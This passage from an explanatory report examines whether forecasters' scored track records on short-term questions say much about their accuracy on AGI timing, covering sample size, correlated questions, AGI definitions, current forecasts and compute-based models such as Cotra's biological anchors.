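| 5 years | 8 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0 | – | – |

Of the 1,710 questions in the sample, 46 are in the category "artificial intelligence". Of those, 13 have a forecast made a year ahead, and one has a forecast made three years ahead.

Luck matters far more in the small samples. For a calibrated forecaster who always says 30% or 70%, luck typically moves the average score by about 0.004 over 1,710 independent questions, 0.03 over 46 and 0.05 over 13. The Community Prediction's score of 0.254 a year ahead is no better than always saying 50%, but with only 13 questions, bad luck could easily explain it. Only one question has a forecast from three years ahead, which is too few to judge by. The Metaculus Prediction was about 8 percentage points from the outcome and the Community Prediction about 54, so Metaculus looks either very accurate or worse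 than always saying 50%, depending on which forecast one scores.

The Metaculus Prediction did better on AI questions a year ahead (0.107) than at resolution (0.128). Each row covers a different set of questions, so this doesn't show that AI is easier to predict from further away. Only questions that were open for at least a year can have a forecast from a year ahead, and Grilo warned that long-lived questions tend to resolve yes less often, which makes low scores easier to get.

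Grilo's warning is sound, but the link he found is weak, with a correlation of −0.129 across all questions, so it may explain only a little of the pattern. Measuring the effect of distance properly would require scoring the same questions at different times.

Correcting for base rates is difficult too. One method is to divide each score by the score from always forecasting the base rate. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers this method for rain forecasts in a wet place and a dry one, and objects that it also magnifies differences in skill, by more in one place than in the other. He concludes that scores from different tournaments can't be compared fairly if the events in them happen at different rates. This is one more reason not to rely on a forecaster's score on one set of questions to measure how well she would do on another.

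### Questions with shared causes

The counts in Grilo's table also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because many AI questions depend on the same things, such as the supply of chips. A forecaster who doesn't foresee a chip shortage could be wrong about benchmark scores, company budgets and product launches in the same year, and these errors would be closer to one mistake than to many.

There is a standard formula for this, which survey researchers use when they interview several people from the same household. Suppose scores on single questions have variance σ². If the n questions are independent, the variance of the average score is σ²/n. If the scores on any two questions have an average correlation of r, it is

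(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

which is the variance one would get from a smaller number of independent questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 64 questions and r = 0.1, the effective number is 64/7.3, or about 9. The 0.1 is invented, and the true correlation could be higher or lower. At 0.02 the effective number would be 28, and at 0.3 it would be 3. Adding more questions of the same kind helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.1, a thousand questions would have an effective number just under 10.

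For the forecaster who always says 30% or 70%, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the typical effect of luck over 64 questions from about 0.02 to about 0.06. The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on Metaculus's 64 AI questions, which is 0.043 better than always saying 50%. With that correlation, luck could account for the difference. Metaculus simulated what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score, assuming that each question resolved independently. Allowing for shared causes would have spread the simulated scores more widely, so the actual score would have been even less informative about how good the forecasts were.

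When many questions depend on the same event, one lucky guess can also look like broad skill. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics and the economy in 2025, where many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. Suppose, for illustration, that the election is an even bet and that there are 100 questions, each with a 90% chance of a yes if the Republican wins and 10% if the Democrat does. An honest forecaster says 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes a Republican win says 90% to every question, and can expect a score of about 0.09 if he is right about the election and about 0.73 if he is wrong.

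On average the gambler does much worse than the honest forecaster. But in a large field, some people will have gambled on the winner, and they will top the table with what looks like an excellent record over 100 questions, though it depends on one guess. The same could happen with AI if a few forecasters had assumed, without good reason, that progress would be fast or that chips would be plentiful. This is a bigger problem for someone who picks the top forecaster than for someone who uses the crowd's median, because the median doesn't select for lucky gamblers.

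Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing or weighting questions differently. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that an event included twice in a contest counts for more in everyone's accuracy, and suggests that giving each block of related questions equal weight might be better. *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests how well language models forecast, treats its questions as independent and notes that this could overstate confidence that one model is better than another. It justifies the assumption on the grounds that its questions come from many fields and sources. This justification is weaker for questions that are all about AI, because they have much more in common.

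### Drawing a question from the pool

A forecaster's average score on a pool of questions is the right guide to her score on one picked at random from that pool. If she averages 0.148, her expected score on that question is 0.148. She may do much better or worse, but someone who knows only the average has no reason to expect either. Her past average is also a sensible estimate of her score on the next question the platform adds, if new questions are of the same kinds in the same proportions and the world doesn't change too much.

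People ask about AGI timing because so much depends on the answer. The question is still open, and it was not picked at random from a pool of resolved questions. Even the resolved AI questions on Metaculus are not a random sample of the AI questions there. In March 2023, Grilo counted 199 questions in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, of which 50 had resolved.

The mix of questions in a pool also depends on what interests the question writers and which data are easy to get. Paleka and colleagues note that the prediction market Polymarket has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency prices. In their breakdown of 6,402 *ForecastBench* questions, just over half come from one database of armed conflicts. A forecaster's average over those questions would mostly measure how well she predicts armed conflict, although the benchmark covers many other subjects.

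The forecaster with 90 good questions and 10 bad ones shows how much the choice of question can matter. Let w be the probability that the AGI question is like the ten on which she averaged 0.40, and assume that otherwise it is like the ninety on which she averaged 0.12. Her expected score on it is

0.12 × (1 − w) + 0.40 × w

For a question drawn at random, w is 0.1 and the expected score is 0.148, as before. If w is 0.5, the expected score is 0.26. It exceeds 0.25 when w is above about 0.46, and then someone with no other information would do better to say 50% than to follow her. We can't work out w from her scores, because it depends on how the AGI question differs from the ones that already have answers.

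## How does the question of AGI timing differ from the questions that have been scored?

AGI may be decades away, while most questions in a typical track record resolved within months. A forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI is improving and still score well on questions that resolve that soon. Suppose she expects AGI in ten years, but AI advances at only 80% of the pace she assumed. After six months, AI is about five weeks behind where she expected, so her forecast of a benchmark score would be only slightly off. But AGI arrives two and a half years later than she predicted.

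Forecasters can also do well on short-term questions by predicting that little will change. For example, "probably not" is usually a good answer to whether Congress will pass an AI law this month. Over twenty years, "no change" is no longer a safe guess, and there is time for wars, discoveries and new governments that nobody has thought of.

### The missing long questions

Questions about distant events are mostly missing from track records, as Grilo's counts showed, because few of them have resolved. Their absence can make good forecasts look biased. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster predicts the dates of twenty AI milestones, and gives each a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. At the end of 2028, about five of them will have happened, all well before her median date. The other fifteen will still be open, so they won't be scored. She will seem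 to always expect AI to advance too slowly, even though her forecasts are sound.

This affects the findings of Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies underestimated progress. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030, and it had reached 94% by September 2026. That was a real error, but a forecast for 2030 that was too high couldn't have been shown to be wrong yet. The comparisons are fairer where the forecast date has passed. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, which is a much less dramatic underestimate.

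### Feedback and reward

Nobody can practise forecasting the date of AGI the way weather forecasters practise, by learning every day whether they were right. The question will have only one answer, which may come too late to help anyone forecast it better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a similar problem keeps forecasting research focused on the short term, since scientists don't want to wait fifty years for a result.

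A question about AGI timing may take decades to resolve, which weakens the incentive to forecast it well. If someone could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a $100 prize paid in 2050 would be worth about $31 to them in 2026. A forecaster who wants to climb a leaderboard has even less reason to spend a week on AGI when she could spend it on ten questions that resolve this year. A good record therefore shows how well she forecasts when accuracy earns a reward fairly soon. She may put less work into her AGI forecast, or leave it unchanged for months after the evidence has changed.

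### AI that speeds up AI research

Good forecasters often start from what has happened before and adjust a little for what is new. Astral Codex Ten suggests that although this method usually works and reasoning from first principles usually fails, first principles may do better on AI. If so, a forecaster could have earned her record with a method that doesn't suit the AGI question.

The past would be an especially poor guide if AI began to do much of the work of improving AI, and there is some evidence that this has started. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed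 up its own development?* It concluded that most of the acceleration was due to AI.

This estimate should be treated with caution. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the published version. METR also warned that the benchmarks may exaggerate the real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

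In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calculate that AI's contribution has made AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Short-run accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy about AGI timing. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the old pace of progress, and progress is now twice as fast. If it stays twice as fast, AGI is five years away. If the pace also doubles at the end of each year, AGI is two and a half years away. The two cases are identical for the first twelve months, so questions that resolve within that time can't distinguish a forecaster who expects the pace to hold steady from one who expects it to keep doubling.

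### What counts as AGI

The answer to a question about a benchmark score is usually a published number. People disagree about what AGI is, so each question about AGI needs its own definition, and these definitions differ a great deal.

Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI. In an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system had to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

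- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, at the level of a contest for chatbots called the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
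- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore its 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

An AI system could pass all four and still be unable to do most people's jobs. A much more capable system could also fail on a technicality, since a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers. If people disagreed about whether a system qualified, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice would vote.

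The harder question is about when the first "general" AI system will be devised. The system's requirements only have to be ones that some humans can meet, according to a copy of the question on another site, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The first requirement is passing a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text, and judges ask questions designed to expose a machine. Another is having enough robotic skill to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

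The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different kind of definition in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The question asks whether more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that such a system exists, so a forecaster has to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

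LEAP's definition sounds harder to meet than either of Metaculus's, but meeting one organisation's definition doesn't guarantee meeting the other's. An AI system could outperform nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers without being able to assemble a model car. Another could pass every Metaculus test but fall short of LEAP's definition because it was too expensive or did badly in one occupation.

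The dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra shows how a question can become hard to settle. When Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, disputed that it was, as the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported. Neither score shows whether Astra could fool a determined judge for two hours or whether it outperforms the best tenth of accountants. In late 2025 there was a similar claim about Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and Transformer's *The unseen acceleration*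 (2025) called that claim an overstatement.

Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions each year, and counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the AGI prediction is the only one of the nine without a definition, so it's unclear how anyone could grade it.

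Small differences in wording can change people's answers by decades. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a combined answer of 2042 for when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer for when it would be possible to automate all occupations was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The two events sound almost the same, and the researchers who ran the survey don't fully understand why the dates are 56 years apart. The gap can't be explained by a difference in forecasting skill, because both answers came from the same survey.

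### Current forecasts

Metaculus forecasters have pushed back their date for weakly general AI. On 31 August 2025, the median forecast in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027, with the middle half of the probability between January 2026 and June 2030. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave the median as 23 August 2028.

The forecast date for general AI has moved less. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 on 9 August 2025, with the middle half running from November 2027 to December 2041. Metaculus's page for the easier question (Anthony, 2020) showed that this median was June 2033 at the end of October. By the following July it was back to October 2032. None of these figures reflects METR's November report.

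LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote these dates without the condition, which makes AGI sound nearer than the panel thinks. The experts' conditional forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches one half some time between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

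The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones, such as the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, the group said its dates had become slightly earlier.

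In November, the group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Such a system could presumably write code too, so the April dates for an automated coder are probably out of date. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is much closer to AGI in the usual sense, will arrive before 2028.

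| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | August 2025 | Weakly general AI | April 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | General AI | July 2032 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
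| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |

These dates span more than twenty years, but the table doesn't show how much of that range comes from disagreement about AI. The same person could expect weakly general AI in 2028 and AGI by LEAP's definition in 2050 without contradiction.

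### Learning before AGI arrives

A forecast of when AGI will arrive implies a yes-or-no forecast for each year, and people can score that part each time a year ends without AGI. In August 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026. If it didn't, the Brier score for that forecast is 0.25², or about 0.06. A 5% forecast would score 0.0025.

This evidence builds up slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived, and another gives it 10%. If we start out thinking they are equally likely to be right, five years without AGI should only move us to about 60–40 in favour of the first, and ten years to about 70–30. But if AGI arrived in the first year, we should favour the second by five to one.

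A forecast of a distant date can be proved wrong soon if the event comes early. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI's AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although full validation could take years.

Scoring a forecast on the years that have passed also requires agreement that AGI didn't arrive in them. In the early version of Metaculus's weakly general AI question, the answer is the date someone first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judges accept that system only later. The question could therefore stay open for all of 2026 and then resolve to a date in 2025.

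A median can also move later only because time has passed. Suppose that after August 2025, Metaculus forecasters had ruled out the dates that passed without weakly general AI but otherwise kept their views. Roughly 36% of their original probability lay before 26 July 2026, assuming it was spread evenly between the published quartiles. Removing it would have moved the median to about the middle of 2029, but the actual median was August 2028. The forecasters may have come to expect faster progress even though their median moved later by sixteen months, or some of them may still have thought that a qualifying system already existed.

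Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed too much for any one of his dates to be treated as settled, even though they don't all refer to exactly the same milestone. When the AI 2027 project began in mid-2024, his median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2027. By April 2025 it was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten. At the end of that year he put his prediction at "around 2030", as quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, because things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In November 2026, he and his colleagues were back to 2027.

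They don't show which date was right. A good forecaster should change a forecast in response to strong new evidence, and the METR report may have been strong enough to justify the change. The group may also have overreacted to an uncertain estimate from one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than a 50% chance.

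Whether events have so far followed the forecasters' predictions depends on what one measures. The AI Futures Project had estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, this figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The project's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of what it had predicted for that point. By August 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70–90%. In November it used METR's report to estimate that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up matters most for a forecast that relies on AI improving itself, but it is also one of the hardest things to measure from outside an AI company.

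The November forecast may be hard to score even after 2027, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive has called for one, and several other AI companies have supported him. If they slow down and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecasters can reasonably say their condition wasn't met.

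## What does access to hardware have to do with forecasting AGI?

Metaculus used hardware access as its example of a driver. It is a good example because some of the best-known AGI forecasts are made by estimating how much computation AGI will take and then working out when AI developers will have that much. Anyone who forecasts this way has to be right about chips and several other things.

### From chips to capability

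Researchers measure the computation that goes into training an AI system in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. How many FLOP a company can afford depends on its budget and the price:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, $1 billion buys 10²⁷. If factories can't make enough advanced chips, or enough of the fast memory those chips need, prices rise and each dollar buys less. A company also needs capital to buy the chips and enough electricity to run them. Export rules determine who can buy them. A US ban on selling advanced chips to China would make it harder for Chinese companies to build AGI, but it might leave more chips for American companies, so its effect on the date of the first AGI depends on who is ahead.

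A data centre needs chips, memory and electricity, so the scarcest of the three limits how much capacity companies can run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies can get enough chips for 10 gigawatts (GW) of new data centres, enough memory for 9 GW and enough electricity for 5 GW. They can run only 5 GW. A forecaster who was right about chips and memory but expected plenty of electricity would score well on two questions out of three, but she would forecast 9 GW of new capacity, nearly twice the actual amount.

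Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same hardware. Open Philanthropy combines the two as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If one FLOP with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software, a 2025 training run has ten times the effective compute of a 2020 run that used the same number of FLOP. Open Philanthropy assumes in this framework that developers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up today's methods, without needing a fundamentally new approach.

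Some evidence suggests that capability grows steadily with compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The paper measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a software task that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. This relationship held fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains seemed to level off in the largest models. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and most of the time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores.

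### How an error about hardware changes the date

Suppose AGI needs R times today's effective compute, physical compute grows by a factor h each year, and algorithms improve by a factor a. Then

years until AGI = log R / log (h × a)

If AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, it is three years away when hardware grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 2.5x a year, because effective compute then grows 10x a year. If a chip shortage cuts hardware growth to 1.5x a year, effective compute grows only 3.75x a year and AGI is about 5.2 years away.

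| AGI requirement, relative to today | Hardware growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000x | 4x | 10x | 3 |
| 1,000x | 1.5x | 3.75x | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000x | 4x | 10x | 6 |
| 1,000,000x | 1.5x | 3.75x | 10.5 |

Failing to foresee the shortage, like other errors about the pace of progress, affects a forecast of next year's benchmark scores much less than a forecast of AGI timing. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 60% and rises by 10 percentage points whenever effective compute grows tenfold. A forecaster who didn't foresee the shortage would predict 70% for next year, and the actual score would be about 66%. Her benchmark forecast would be off by only about four points, even though the same mistake would put her AGI forecast off by more than two years.

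Now suppose she is right about hardware and algorithms but wrong about how much compute AGI requires. It requires a million times today's effective compute, not a thousand, so it takes six years instead of three. Her forecasts of chip prices, budgets and next year's benchmark scores would still be accurate, because none of them depends on that requirement. This is an example of Metaculus's point that knowing the drivers may not be enough.

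A forecaster who is wrong about hardware can still get the date nearly right, but only by luck, when a second mistake cancels out the first. Suppose the requirement is a million and there is no shortage, so the true answer is six years. Someone who expects both a shortage and a requirement of a thousand will say 5.2 years.

### When less hardware also means slower algorithms

The example assumes that a chip shortage leaves algorithms improving at the same rate. This may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues take the opposite extreme and assume that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. A slowdown in hardware then has two effects: companies train smaller systems than they otherwise would, and they discover better algorithms more slowly. If new ideas also get harder to find at a steady rate, the result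 is a simple proportion:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant estimated from past data. These are logarithmic growth rates, so halving a growth rate of 4x a year gives 2x a year.

In the example, the shortage would cut algorithmic progress from 2.5x a year to about 1.3x, and a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about ten years instead of 5.2.

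Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. AI systems would then be able to do month-long software tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the past trend continued. The delay increases from four years to seven for doing them 80% of the time, because AI systems would have further to go to reach that milestone when the slowdown starts.

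Halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% even when the researchers relaxed the extreme assumption and allowed for the work of human staff as well as compute. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays get longer, rising from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more hardware. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, then research labour matters more than it does in the model, and a chip shortage might delay AGI by less. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so a shortage would limit how many a company could run.

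### Cotra's biological anchors

People have been forecasting AGI from compute for decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted in about 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s. All three based their estimates on how many operations the human brain performs per second.

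The most influential forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. She used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", including the computation a human brain performs and the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted these to get a probability distribution for the compute required, then forecast chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate the probability that developers could afford enough compute by each year. That probability was about 46% for 2050, and she gave 2050 as her overall median. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

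Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reviews the report using figures John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of compute, so she more or less foresaw the huge construction of data centres. But effective compute grew 10.7x a year, while she had expected 3.6x. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved about 3x a year instead of the 1.3x she had assumed. She had also left out the growing length of training runs.

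The difference between 3.6x and 10.7x is enormous over a long period. The gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI in her report was about twelve orders of magnitude. At a steady 3.6x a year, closing it takes about 22 years, and at 10.7x it takes about 12. (Her own date was later than the first figure suggests, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something so broad. She said she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

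Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's date for AGI was about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so this is a comparison with other people's current forecasts, and the median expert on the LEAP panel still gives 2050 if AGI arrives this century. Her error about algorithms is much better established than her error about the date. If Cotra had been scored only on questions about chips and data centres, her record would have looked impressive and wouldn't have revealed the error about algorithms.

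The compute requirement may matter as much as the growth rate. Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research. *Takeoff speeds update* reruns it with effective compute growing about 12x a year instead of 2.5x, and with the requirement cut from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³². With these changes, the model reaches full automation of the economy around 2030. Astral Codex Ten gives the same date for Crox's rerun and attributes it to the new growth figures, but a ten-thousandfold cut in the requirement equals almost four years of growth at 12x a year. The cut is based on a judgement that today's AI could already automate 1–10% of AI research tasks, which is much harder to check than chip prices.

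Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised Cotra for using single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress, which made her forecast too narrow. Her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project also works with effective compute, but it doesn't use the human brain to estimate how much is needed. The first version of its model extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would have, which weakens this method. In 2026 the project added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI.

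A simplified calculation shows how the uplift method produces a date. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the gain doubled every eight months instead, this would take almost three years.

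Hardware doesn't appear in this calculation, but it affects how long the gain takes to double. If chips become scarce, the doubling time may lengthen, and a date extrapolated from past growth will be too early. The full model includes forecasts of compute for this reason.

### Compute forecasts and AGI forecasts from the same people

If compute largely determined when AGI arrives, people's compute forecasts should roughly match their AGI forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about both compute and AGI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

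Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' median answers about hardware and algorithms into Cotra's model and keeps her estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI. The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years. Cotra's figure for both was 2.5 years. Over a decade, the physical compute in the largest run would grow about 12-fold on the superforecasters' figures and 256-fold on hers. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their question covered only image recognition.

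Hadshar, who worked with the tournament's organisers, repeated the exercise with a model from Epoch AI that estimates the requirement from how AI systems have improved with scale. The table compares the results with superforecasters' answers when asked about AGI directly.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, Cotra's inputs | 8% | 46% | – | 78% |
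| Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Epoch AI's model, superforecasters' inputs | – | 38% | 53% | 66% |
| Direct forecast: Nick Bostrom says AGI exists | 1% | 20.5% | – | 75% |
| Direct forecast: AGI | – | – | 13% | – |
| Direct forecast: transformative AI | – | – | 3.75% | – |

The choice of compute forecasts makes a big difference. In Epoch's model, as Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, reports, the median date for transformative AI is 2036 with Epoch's own inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The biggest single reason is growth in spending, for which Epoch used a range of 34–91% a year and the superforecasters' answers implied 6–11%. In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' inputs move the median from 2050 to around 2090, or to around 2080 according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

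The direct forecasts depend on how the question is worded. They are close to those from Cotra's model when the question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. But for transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a probability of 3.75%, while Cotra's model gives 35%.

Part of this gap comes from differing definitions. In the survey, transformative AI meant world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year. Cotra's model estimates when someone could afford to train a sufficiently capable system, and the economy might take a long time to change after that. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, so they evidently thought it could exist without such rapid growth.

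But 13% is also far below 35%. The most likely explanation is that many superforecasters didn't accept Cotra's requirement, or doubted that any amount of compute would be enough with current methods. Teams in the tournament argued that AGI might need new breakthroughs and that the last few per cent of the problem might be the hardest. If AGI can't arrive without the compute, the two figures imply only a little over a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2070 if there is enough compute by then.

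Some of the gap may come from careless answering. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2100, less than the 3.75% they gave to the same event by 2070. The survey came after the tournament and did not reward accuracy. It also had 78 superforecasters, while the compute questions had 31 or 32, so the medians come from different groups.

Even so, nobody could have worked out these superforecasters' AGI forecasts from their compute forecasts. Scoring the superforecasters on compute would test one part of their reasoning, but not their views on how much compute AGI needs or whether compute alone is enough.

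### The accuracy of hardware forecasts

The compute forecasts did badly on the first checks. The superforecasters' median forecast, made more than two years ahead, was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would use $35 million of compute. Hadshar notes that, by Epoch's estimate, OpenAI had already spent $50 million on training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. That figure wasn't public at the time, which partly excuses the error.

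The superforecasters also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. By 2023, Epoch's estimate was outside the 90% range around their median. Some participants used outdated prices and so predicted that compute would cost more in the future than it already did. Cotra's forecast was also too low, but by less. This was partly because the superforecasters' question asked about retail prices, while she allowed for the discounts that big companies get.

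Metaculus forecasters had made the opposite mistake in Open Philanthropy's tournament, where they overestimated progress on compute. Hardware forecasts therefore don't have one consistent bias that a reader could correct for. The two tournaments also asked different questions, so "hardware" covers more than one kind of forecast.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, which it defines as those with 100 megawatts of capacity. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the total was 36 GW in 2024. The median expert expected 92 GW by the end of 2030, superforecasters 86 GW, and members of the public 83 GW. The International Energy Agency's projections run from 62 to 108 GW.

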